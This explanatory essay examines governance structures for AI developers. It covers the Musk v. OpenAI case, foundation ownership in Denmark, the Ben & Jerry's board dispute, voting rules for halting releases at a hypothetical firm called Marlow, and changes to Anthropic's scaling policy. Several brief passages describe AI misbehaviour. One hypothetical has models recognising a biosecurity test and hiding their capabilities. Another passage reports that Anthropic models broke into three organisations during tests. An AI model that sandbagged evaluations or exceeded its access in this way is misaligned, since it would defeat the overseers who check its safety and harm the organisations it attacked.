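Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, covers the case into August. The judge formally adopted the verdict on 20 May. Musk had asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal before the rest of the case ended, but she had not granted one, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In his remaining claims, he accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition. The judge doubted those claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments and appointed a mediator on 1 July.

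The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's promises. Musk could afford years of litigation and had a right to sue that almost nobody else had, but he lost because he sued too late. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust case, so the state may still be able to sue when a donor is too late. But the current attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion.

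### Can a small body represent humanity?

Critics of these proposals can fairly object that no trust, committee or charity represents eight billion people. The number of members is the easier part of this problem. Suppose 60% of the public would want Marlow to wait until it finishes its tests, and everyone invited to a random panel agreed to serve. A panel of 11 would have a majority for waiting about 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98% of the time.

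Deciding whom to include in the lottery is much harder. Anthropic's trial drew only on Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. A worldwide lottery would need translators, travel money and the cooperation of governments, including some that might punish people for their answers. People who accepted a place might also differ from those who declined, most obviously in having more spare time.

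Supporters of public representation often reply, correctly, that investors do not represent humanity either, but investors do not claim to. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that investors should have control because they are paid last. Citizens on a panel have no such financial claim, so their authority would have to come from a law or from a charter that investors accepted when they bought their shares.

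How representative the panel needs to be also depends on its job. If it decided how much danger the world should accept in return for faster medical research, people in many countries could reasonably ask who gave it that right. If it only decided whether Marlow had finished the tests it promised, it would mainly need independence, good technical advice and access to the results.

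## Companies owned by foundations or bound by a mission board

A citizens' panel at an AI company would have to stay independent through changes of management and many rounds of investment. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are too new to show whether that is possible. Danish foundations have controlled large companies for much longer, and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has had a board to protect its social mission since 2000.

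### How a foundation controls a listed company

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. The founder usually creates it by giving it shares in the company, and can never take them back. Most of these foundations aim to preserve and develop the company and to spend its dividends on a cause such as research or the arts, as Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*. Nobody owns the foundation, and its board usually chooses its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

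Foundation ownership is rare worldwide but important in Denmark, where foundations control the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the shipping group Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. Thomsen estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Danish jobs and 70% of the Danish stock market's value.

Like founders, foundations can keep control through shares that carry extra votes. If a foundation held 25 of Marlow's 100 shares, and each of its shares carried ten votes while the others carried one, it would have 77% of the votes, while outside investors would receive three-quarters of the dividends. Novo Nordisk's foundation is in a similar position, with about a quarter of the shares and more than 70% of the votes, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*.

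Marlow could sell another 174 ordinary shares before the foundation lost its majority, if investors were willing to buy them. Thomsen reports that large institutions have refused to buy new share issues of this kind in recent decades. American investors are evidently less strict, since they bought Anthropic's shares knowing the founders would outvote them.

A Danish government agency checks that each foundation obeys the law and its own charter. A foundation needs the agency's approval to change its charter. The agency can also send in an outside auditor or replace the foundation's board, though it rarely does. It cannot interfere in ordinary business decisions.

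American law makes it hard to copy this model. In 1969, Congress limited a private foundation, together with people connected to it, to 20% of a company's voting stock. A foundation that holds more must pay a tax of 10% of the excess's value, and later 200% if it still has not sold the excess. Congress feared that running a business would lead foundation managers to neglect their charitable work.

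### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), the main study of whether these companies take a longer view, followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies outside finance from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for companies in general. Thomsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, industry and profitability, and also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

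Foundation-owned companies borrowed less. The share of their assets funded by equity was 11 percentage points higher than at other companies and six points higher than at family companies. A company with less debt can survive longer without revenue, which would help an AI developer that had to delay a model.

Managers also stayed longer at foundation-owned companies, which had about seven fewer departures of senior managers a year per 100 companies, after adjustment. But a loss in the previous year was followed by about 11 extra departures per 100 foundation-owned companies, compared with about three per 100 others, which eliminated the difference. These foundations seem patient with managers mainly while the company makes money, although the pattern was less clear among large companies.

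Thomsen and colleagues found that, among companies that reached the age of 30, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had gone by the age of 60, compared with 80% of the others. However, many of the companies they count as gone had been bought, and foundations rarely sell. Part of the gap therefore reflects foundations' reluctance to sell rather than better management. Foundation-owned companies were also not clearly less likely than family companies to close or be taken over in a given year.

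The evidence on profits is mixed. Thomsen's review cites research on Danish companies between 2000 and 2012, which found that large foundation-owned companies earned higher returns on their assets than other large companies, while small ones earned lower returns than their peers. Foundation-owned companies also grew more slowly, by 4.8% a year against 6.7% for other companies. At those rates, sales of €100 million would grow to about €176 million and €218 million respectively over 12 years. Slower growth may matter more to an AI developer than to a brewer, because a developer that grew more slowly than its rivals could lose its customers and its best researchers.

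Norway offers a closer parallel to stakeholder control. Its traditional savings banks had no shareholders. Depositors and other stakeholders elected the people who chose the directors. Bøhren and Josefsen (2013) found that these banks earned 0.88% on their assets between 1985 and 2002, compared with 0.32% at shareholder-owned commercial banks. The savings banks did especially well in the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992 because they had taken fewer financial risks. They needed that caution for their own survival, so it is weak evidence of how they would have handled risks that fell mainly on other people.

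Some evidence on how foundation-owned companies treat outsiders comes from environmental and social scores. Copenhagen Business School's *Research: Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* summarises a study of listed companies around the world from 2003 to 2020, which found that foundation-owned companies scored higher than comparable companies. An earlier version, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, found that they scored higher than matched family companies but only "no worse" than another matched group. Such scores depend heavily on what companies disclose, and a company can score well without having given up a profitable product.

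### Would these companies have lasted anyway?

Founders don't give failing companies to foundations. A typical founder might set up a foundation some 30 years after starting the business, often because no heir wants to run it, so companies that collapsed early never enter the foundation-owned group. Comparing only companies at least 30 years old removes part of this bias, but not the part that comes from founders choosing foundation ownership for companies they judged strong enough to stand on their own.

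Thomsen and colleagues accept that cautious, long-lived companies may attract foundation ownership, rather than foundation ownership making companies cautious and long-lived. Studying companies that change owners is a better test. In 2015, Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant effect on financial performance. This suggests that the switch does not greatly help or harm a company financially, but it leaves open whether a new foundation makes a company more careful.

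There are two more reasons to be cautious about this research. Nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, helped pay for the main study, and its authors disclosed this only in a 2019 *Corrigendum*. Foundation ownership is also so rare that researchers have few cases to study. In an article for the Carlsberg Foundation, Thomsen very roughly estimates that there are 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies worldwide, or 0.002% of all companies.

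Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies whose cash flow can pay for much of their expansion. Anthropic and OpenAI depend heavily on outside money, so neither resembles the companies in the Danish sample.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Novo Nordisk shows how quickly a foundation can act. By 2025, sales of its weight-loss drug Wegovy were growing more slowly and the company's share price had fallen. In August, Mike Doustdar replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the board as an observer.

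The company's board, chaired by Helge Lund, then proposed to add a few directors with new skills and keep most of the existing ones. The foundation wanted a much larger change. On 21 October, Lund announced that the two sides could not agree. In a statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), he said that the board had called a special shareholders' meeting after considering the foundation's "control of the majority of votes". With that majority, the foundation did not need to persuade the board.

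The meeting took place on 14 November, 24 days later. Lund, his deputy and five other directors stepped down, and shareholders elected Sørensen as chair, as Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that day. Only five directors remained from the old board, and employees had elected four of them.

The foundation wanted to speed up restructuring and restore momentum, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation*. It also wanted to move faster on selling to American consumers, according to Particle.news. These were commercial reasons, and most outside investors presumably wanted a recovery too. But the method startled some observers, including one with nearly 20 years' experience who could not recall such a large shake-up happening all at once at a company of this size (Fortune, 2025). Investors who disliked the new board could sell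 their shares, but they could not have outvoted the foundation.

A foundation with these votes could just as quickly replace a board that rushed an unsafe drug to market, but in 2025 the foundation used them to make a company move faster. If Marlow's model were selling badly, a foundation that depended on the company's dividends might replace cautious directors with people who would release the next model sooner.

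In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies performed better when they were run more separately from their foundations. They suggest that this distance makes the foundation's board look at the company much as an outside owner would. Their sample was small (121 Danish companies, according to Hansmann's 2012 seminar abstract). Sørensen's appointment brought the foundation and the company closer together, although the foundation proposed him only for a limited period and he was to hand the chair of its holding company to Lars Green. The OpenAI Foundation also shares most of its directors with the business it supervises.

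### The promise in the Ben & Jerry's sale

Ben & Jerry's was sold to the consumer goods group Unilever in 2000 for a reported $326 million. In the merger agreement, Unilever promised that Ben & Jerry's would keep an independent board to lead its social mission and protect the integrity of its brand, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The board's authority came from a contract with the company's new owner, whereas the Novo Nordisk Foundation has its own votes.

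The arrangement held for two decades but began to fail in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued, arguing that the merger agreement gave its independent board authority to protect the brand, as Fortune (2022) reported. The two sides settled that year, and Zinger kept the rights.

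So the board could adopt a policy, but Unilever could sell the part of the business the policy covered. An AI company's owner could similarly license a restricted model to another firm that had made no safety promise.

Ben & Jerry's sued again in 2024. It accused Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and, later, of suppressing planned criticism of President Donald Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported its activism. It also said that Unilever had not paid $4.5 million due under the 2022 settlement. Unilever denied the censorship and said that the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

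### How Magnum emptied the board

In December 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake. Magnum, now the parent of Ben & Jerry's, almost immediately set a nine-year term limit for directors on the brand's independent board, counting years they had already served. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, and two other directors.

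Three more directors had until 23 December to complete training, accept the new rules and sign what the board called an "allegiance pledge", according to Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal* (2025). By late January, six of the eight directors had gone. The remaining two both had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The independent directors said Magnum also blocked their attempt to appoint a former employee.

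Magnum denies removing anyone improperly. It argues that some directors became "ineligible" because of the term limits and others because of alleged misconduct, and that its changes follow the merger agreement and normal corporate practice. Term limits are common, and a board that picks its own members can stagnate. But an owner that can invent a new qualification during a dispute and apply it retroactively can remove almost any director without formally dismissing her.

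Funding was another weak point, because the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which makes grants to other nonprofits, relied on contributions from the company. The foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026 after Magnum stopped funding it, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum said it was committed to continuing the funding.

On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. Most of these concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, which was the reason for having the independent board. He held that the "plain meaning" of the merger agreement gave the independent directors and the foundation no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*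 (2026) reports that the directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments.

The dispute has since become more personal. In March, Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, saying that it had tried to vilify and intimidate her into leaving. Unilever and Magnum want the court to dismiss her case. In September, Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

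Cohen has asked Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who share its values, and has threatened a boycott if Magnum refuses. He told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the dispute was about whether the company would keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with". Like DeepMind's founders, he is seeking independence from an owner that has little reason to grant it.

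### Why foundations last and the mission board did not

| | Danish industrial foundation | Ben & Jerry's independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Its own shares and votes | A contract with the owner |
| Appointments | Usually made by its sitting members | Blocked by the owner, according to the directors |
| Changes to its rules | The state must approve changes to its charter | The owner imposed new eligibility rules; directors are challenging them |
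| Money | Dividends on its own shares | Contributions from a company the owner controls |
| Enforcement | A state agency can step in | The directors cannot sue on the company's behalf |

The most important difference is probably voting power. Novo Nordisk's directors gave way within weeks because the foundation could replace them. Ben & Jerry's directors had to go to court, and after nearly two years of litigation most of them had lost their seats. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is closer to the foundations here because it holds a share with its own votes.

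Voting power lasts only if nobody can take it away. A Danish founder who gives a company to a foundation cannot reverse the gift, and an investor cannot buy the foundation. Where a contract creates the power instead, it needs to specify who may sue, who decides whether a director is eligible, and what happens if the company changes hands. It should also set aside money in advance. Ben & Jerry's directors had a detailed agreement and still lost on the question of who may sue.

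The foundations may also last because of their aims. They exist largely to keep a company alive and prosperous, so they seldom have to choose between their purpose and the company's profits. Ben & Jerry's board ran into trouble once its purpose required the company to give up sales. An AI safety purpose would sometimes require the same, which would shrink the foundation's own grants, as could happen at OpenAI.

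The charter could make that choice easier by ranking the two aims. If it required the foundation to protect outside testing even when doing so reduced its dividends, the foundation's board could not treat the lost money as a reason to give in, and a regulator like Denmark's would have a specific promise to enforce.

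## Decision speed, deadlock and amendment

The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board within weeks because its majority of the votes let it act alone. Marlow would probably act much more slowly if its investors, employees and trustees all had to agree first.

### Why mixed groups find it hard to decide

In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) argues that companies usually give control to people who want much the same thing, because voting among people who don't takes up owners' time and can lead to bad decisions. Owners spend the time learning about the issues, arguing and building coalitions. The decisions can be bad because a majority vote counts how many people favour an option, but not how much each of them stands to gain or lose. If 51 owners each gain $1,000 from an early release and 49 each lose $10,000, the release wins the vote even though the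 group loses $439,000 overall.

Investors mostly avoid this problem because every share of common stock has the same claim on profits. Other groups of owners tend to be just as uniform. Farmers' cooperatives typically sell a single crop, although selling several would spread their risk. Employee-owned firms usually belong to people who do the same job, such as bus drivers or senior lawyers. Leading law firms once commonly split earnings among partners strictly by age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but avoided arguments over who deserved more.

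Hansmann bases the argument largely on which kinds of company are common, and admits that it isn't clear whether the main problem is the decision-making process or the decisions themselves. Shared control might also be rare because the founders and investors who set up companies have little reason to offer it.

Investors in AI developers are also less alike than the argument assumes. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computing power and compete with it, so they could gain from a decision that hurts another investor, such as a pension fund. Hansmann's theory is also limited to people who have contracts with a company, such as its lenders, workers and customers, so it leaves out people without contracts whom the company's model harms. Investors may agree quickly partly because nobody represents those people when the decision is made.

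Owners don't vote on most safety decisions. Managers choose which tests to run and when to repeat them, and Anthropic's trust does not manage the company's daily operations, according to Financial Express. When the trustees or their directors step in, they may want to slow the company down. Delay does harm when it holds up something urgent, such as shutting down a dangerous model.

### Hours, weeks and months

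If one of Marlow's AI agents breaks into a hospital's computers, somebody has to stop it within hours. Marlow can take weeks to decide whether to release a new model, and a listed company may need months to change its charter because its shareholders have to vote on the change.

| Type of company | Stop a model (hours) | Approve a release (weeks) | Amend the charter (months) | What settles a tie |
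|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder-controlled | Managers | Managers, or the board if it reserves the decision | The board proposes; a majority of voting shares approves | A tied board motion fails, unless the charter gives someone an extra vote |
| Founder-controlled | The founder, if she runs the company | The founder, or a board she elected | The board proposes; the founder's votes decide | The founder can replace directors |
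| Trust-elected, as at Anthropic | Managers | Managers, or a board on which the trust elects the majority | The board and shareholders, with separate conditions for the trust's share | The seventh director, if the other six split evenly |
| Nonprofit-controlled, as at OpenAI | Managers; the safety committee too, if it hears in time | Managers, unless the committee objects | The board and shareholders, plus the nonprofit's written approval for major changes | The nonprofit can replace directors |
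| Codetermined, as at a large German company | The executive board | The executive board, with the supervisory board's approval for major decisions | Shareholders; workers have no separate vote | The supervisory board chair's casting vote |

Managers or founders make the fastest decisions in every row, because a board of part-time directors can rarely meet within hours. Trustees and employee directors can still influence the response to an emergency by setting the rules beforehand. They could insist that any senior safety engineer at Marlow may shut a model down, that the company cannot punish her if she is wrong, and that only the board may switch the model back on.

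A quick decision may not last, as when OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back within five days of dismissing him.

The effect of a tie also depends on the default. If Marlow needs a majority of its directors to approve a release, a three-three vote blocks the release. If managers can release the model unless a majority objects, the same vote allows it. A company that wants to be cautious should therefore require approval for a release, so that an empty seat or an absent director doesn't make it easier.

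### How many votes should halt a release?

Suppose seven directors must judge whether a model is dangerous. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If it takes four votes to halt a release, the board lets through 3.3% of dangerous models and stops 3.3% of safe ones. If three votes are enough, it lets through 0.5% of dangerous models but stops 14.8% of safe ones.

The better rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the three-vote rule stops about 400 extra safe models for every extra dangerous one it catches. If each mistaken halt costs Marlow $300 million in lost sales, catching each extra dangerous model costs about $120 billion.

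That is worth paying if the model would otherwise cause a $500 billion accident. But Marlow would bear only $10 billion of the damage, so its shareholders would prefer the four-vote rule. Investors and the public can therefore disagree about how many votes a halt should require, even if everyone agrees on the risks.

The calculation also overstates the board's reliability, because real directors' mistakes are rarely independent. They may own the same stock, depend on the same chief executive or read the same briefing. If all seven follow a briefing that is wrong 20% of the time, they will release 20% of dangerous models whether a halt takes three votes or four. Adding more directors who read the same briefing would not help, but giving some of them their own technical advisers might.

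Shared financial interests cause a different problem. For example, three of the seven directors might always vote for release because a delay would lower the value of their shares, while the other four still judge independently.

| Votes needed to halt | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 59.0% | 0.2% |
| Three | 18.1% | 2.7% |

The four-vote rule now fails more often than it works, because all four independent directors must spot the danger. The three-vote rule is much safer and seldom stops a safe model. A low threshold for halting a release is therefore most useful on a board where some directors have a strong reason to want it.

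### Special voting shares as companies age

An arrangement that a company makes permanent can later stop working well. The longest record of such arrangements comes from dual-class companies, whose founders usually hold shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of American companies listing in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points.

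Three years may be too short to see the drawbacks. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) compared American companies from 1980 to 2019, using the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. At the end of the year they listed, dual-class companies had a ratio 14% higher than similar single-class ones. The advantage was larger where a founder still helped run the company, especially a young one. It then faded, and after seven to nine years the dual-class companies had a lower ratio on average than their single-class peers.

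Founders often sell shares after a listing but keep their votes, so they lose less money when they make bad decisions. Companies where the gap between founders' voting power and their shareholdings widened fell sharply in value. However, Cremers and colleagues warn that companies with high valuations may have been better able to insist on dual-class shares when they listed. If whatever made them valuable later disappeared, their value would have fallen regardless of who held the votes.

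Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, tried to deal with this by following companies that changed their voting rules between 1971 and 2022. About 230 adopted dual-class shares and about 350 gave them up. In the year of adoption, the ratio of company value to assets rose by 0.21 compared with companies that kept a single class, or roughly $2.1 billion for a company with $10 billion of assets. The gain had essentially disappeared after ten years.

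When companies no more than 12 years old announced dual-class shares, their stock rose by an average of 2.9% after allowing for market movements. Older companies' stock fell slightly, with an average reaction 3.5 percentage points lower. Older dual-class companies with weak sales also adjusted their investment less to their opportunities, perhaps because founders were reluctant to close projects they had started.

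The effect on innovation is less clear. *Sticking around Too Long* (Kim and Michaely, 2019), an earlier version of the research, reported that dual-class companies became less efficient than single-class ones in innovation, margins and labour productivity as they matured. The 2026 version, with a new co-author and new data, finds that companies produced more patents after adopting dual-class shares and that the increase lasted. A founder whom shareholders cannot dismiss may be more willing to spend years on something useful only to her own company.

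### Should founder control expire?

Cremers and colleagues found that only about 20% of companies with dual-class shares gave them up voluntarily within a decade of listing. Their results support a sunset vote seven years after listing, in which outside shareholders would decide whether to keep the arrangement. Kim and Michaely's 2019 paper called most of the sunsets that companies had adopted ineffective. It favoured rules based on the company's age or a regular vote by holders of the shares with weaker voting rights.

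Kim and colleagues now see a drawback in such rules. When companies without a sunset gave up dual-class shares, their value fell at first, but the value of companies with a sunset did not clearly change. A founder who knows she will lose control may put less work into the company from the start, leaving less value to lose when the change comes. Alternatively, investors may have expected the change and already allowed for it in the share price.

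If Anthropic followed the average pattern, any benefit of founder control to its share price would be gone by about 2035. The founders could still be in control then, because the company's Class F share expires when too few founders remain, not on a set date. But Anthropic is far larger than nearly all the companies in these studies. The studies also measured value to shareholders, so they do not show whether an entrenched founder becomes more or less careful about safety.

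A sunset clause could weaken a safety limit, because the usual proposals give control to ordinary shareholders, who may be the people the limit was meant to restrain. At Anthropic, the trust keeps its seats after the founders' share expires. Marlow could similarly end founder control on a fixed date while its trustees keep their veto over early releases.

### The dispute over staggered boards

Once the founders' special share is gone, Anthropic's board will become staggered, with only some directors up for election each year. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards this century.

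Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen linked staggered boards to lower company value, which would make sense if such boards protected poor directors. In *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) found no such harm. They found gains at companies engaged in innovation or heavily reliant on stakeholder relationships, and both descriptions arguably fit an AI developer.

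Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon then tested both results on up to 2,961 companies over 23 years (*Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The harm disappeared once they allowed for other rules that protect managers, which companies with staggered boards also tend to have. The gain disappeared when they split the 23 years into two periods, so that they no longer had to assume a company's unmeasured characteristics stayed the same throughout. They concluded that a staggered board may help some companies and hurt others, and that no single rule suits them all.

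How long a company has been listed may explain some of the disagreement. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste cite research by Johnson, Karpoff and Yi that links takeover defences such as staggered boards to higher value in the first four years after a listing and lower value later. Anthropic's plan has the opposite timing, since its board would become staggered only after most of the founders had left. That could still be sensible if the aim is to protect its mission from a hostile buyer, but the research gives little reason to expect it to raise the share price.

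### Charters that nobody can change

Suppose Marlow's charter requires every model to pass a particular test for biological weapons risk. If a simple majority of the voting shares can amend the charter, investors can remove the test a few months after it first costs them money. So Marlow raises the requirement to 80% of all outstanding shares. Four years later, its engineers discover that models can recognise the test and hide their capabilities. Marlow proposes a better test, but the holders of 25% of the shares do not vote. Even if every other shareholder votes for it, the proposal gets only 75% and fails.

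Many American companies have also been unable to amend their charters because too few shareholders voted. People who hold shares through a broker often give no voting instructions. Brokers used to vote those shares themselves, generally as management recommended, but in 2012 the New York Stock Exchange stopped them from doing so on charter amendments. Hirst's *Frozen Charters* found 63 companies whose amendments failed over the next three years despite overwhelming shareholder support. At 54 of them, the amendment would have passed under the old rule.

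Hirst estimates that the change left 13% to 15% of American corporations unable to amend part of their charters. One is the oil company Phillips 66, which needs votes from 80% of its outstanding shares to change some provisions, according to *Frozen Charters*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. An outside rule made these companies' charters harder to change without the companies voting for it.

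Anthropic's old 85% threshold for changing its trust might have been almost impossible to reach after the listing, because many small shareholders would not vote. Low turnout is less likely to block ordinary amendments at the company because the founders hold a majority of the votes.

A better charter for Marlow would require only that an independent body finish testing a model before its release, and would let the trustees choose and update the test. Investors could not easily remove the requirement, and trustees with good technical advice could replace a bad test within weeks.

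### Easy to halt, hard to loosen

One answer to the dilemma is to use different thresholds for different decisions. Any three of Marlow's seven directors could halt a release for 60 days, while permanently weakening a safety limit would take six. Unequal thresholds have some precedent. Libnanews reports that Anthropic's founders normally direct their special share by a majority, but that some decisions require more than that.

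If the directors again judge independently and are right 80% of the time, the six-vote rule lets through about 0.04% of harmful changes but blocks 42% of improvements, such as dropping a test that no longer works. A five-vote rule lets through 0.5% of harmful changes and blocks 14.8% of improvements. Five votes may therefore be enough for technical details, with six reserved for the basic promise to test.

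Three directors could abuse their power to halt a release by blocking a safe model until managers agreed to something unrelated, the kind of bargaining Hansmann worries about. Marlow could require them to name the unfinished test or the new evidence of danger, and stop them from using the same reason twice. Halting can also be dangerous. If hospitals already rely on a model, switching it off may harm patients, so Marlow should keep an older version ready to replace it.

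Directors may also hesitate to adopt a rule that is hard to loosen. If they think they will be stuck with a bad limit for ten years, they may prefer a vague promise or none. Marlow could let each new limit run for a year as ordinary policy, and make it hard to change only after the board has confirmed it. Investors could press the board to drop the limit during that year, but a limit that lasted the year would be better tested and easier to defend.

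People will also disagree about what counts as loosening a limit. Replacing a three-month test with a better one that takes two weeks might strengthen the limit, but managers could say the same of almost any shortcut. The trustees should decide which threshold applies. If managers decided, Marlow could call an untested model a "preview" and give it to two million customers without asking the board.

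## Whether safety limits held, company by company

No leading AI developer is known to have written its detailed safety limits into its charter. The companies publish them as policies, which they can change without asking shareholders. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026 and dropped its best-known promise in the first.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

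Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it with stricter safeguards. If those safeguards were not ready, the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the promise covered releases as well as training.

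The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to some models, including filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. But that month it also narrowed the security standard those models had to meet. The standard had required protection against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change, which Anthropic (2026) lists as a "minor revision", extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

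Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has promised a delay in only two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If competitors have such models and can all make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same.

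One careless competitor is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both promises. If Marlow had made the original promise, it would have to wait for its safeguards whatever its rivals did. The new wording would let it go ahead as soon as a rival with poor safeguards built an equally capable model. Investors are also most impatient when a rival succeeds, so the promise would lapse when Marlow most needed it.

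Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic also said that the federal government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for future models alone.

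Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Anthropic's explanation does not mention investors, and there is no public evidence that they asked for the change.

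Critics think Anthropic abandoned its promise before it had to keep it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic gave up its commitment to slow down or stop when it could not be confident about the risks.

Anthropic can reply that it was open about the change, when it could have kept the promise on paper and defined the later safeguards so weakly that it would always meet them. But the promise had helped the company with recruits, governments and others for more than two years, and as far as is publicly known, Anthropic never paused training under it before withdrawing it.

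### What the trustees could do about it

Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 of the policy unanimously, according to Slashdot, so the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust had elected voted for it too. The policy lets the board approve changes "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees could object to the change but not block it. Their comments are not public.

This is the clearest case of a company dropping a costly limit while a body without a financial stake was in a position to defend it. It does not prove that the trust is weak, because its trustees and directors may have found Anthropic's reasons convincing. A trust that serves humanity's interests could reasonably want a careful developer to keep competing.

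The same rewrite gave the trustees a more direct power. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally decide whether those risks are acceptable. But if they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. The trustees could refuse approval without the seventh director's vote.

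Version 3.2, in April 2026, also let the trustees request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. These powers are weak because they come from a policy that the board can rewrite after consulting the trust. There is no public record of the trustees using them.

Anthropic has kept at least two of its newer promises, neither of which required it to give up a product. It published a *Risk Report* (2026) in August. It also aimed to build an automated system that found weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates the system's completion to 6 October, almost three months early.

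### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. It found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

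Dario Amodei said no particular incident prompted the longer delay he announced in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January and transferred more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said the delay would continue if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

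Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help make later models more capable, to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can check them. This could happen soon. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving some of its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR used a different starting point from Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic has built such a model.

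Amodei presented these steps as voluntary. In February, Anthropic had argued that it could not promise to slow down alone. Nine months later it slowed down alone without promising to, so management can end the delay whenever it likes. Version 3.1 of the policy had already clarified that Anthropic could pause even when no rule required it.

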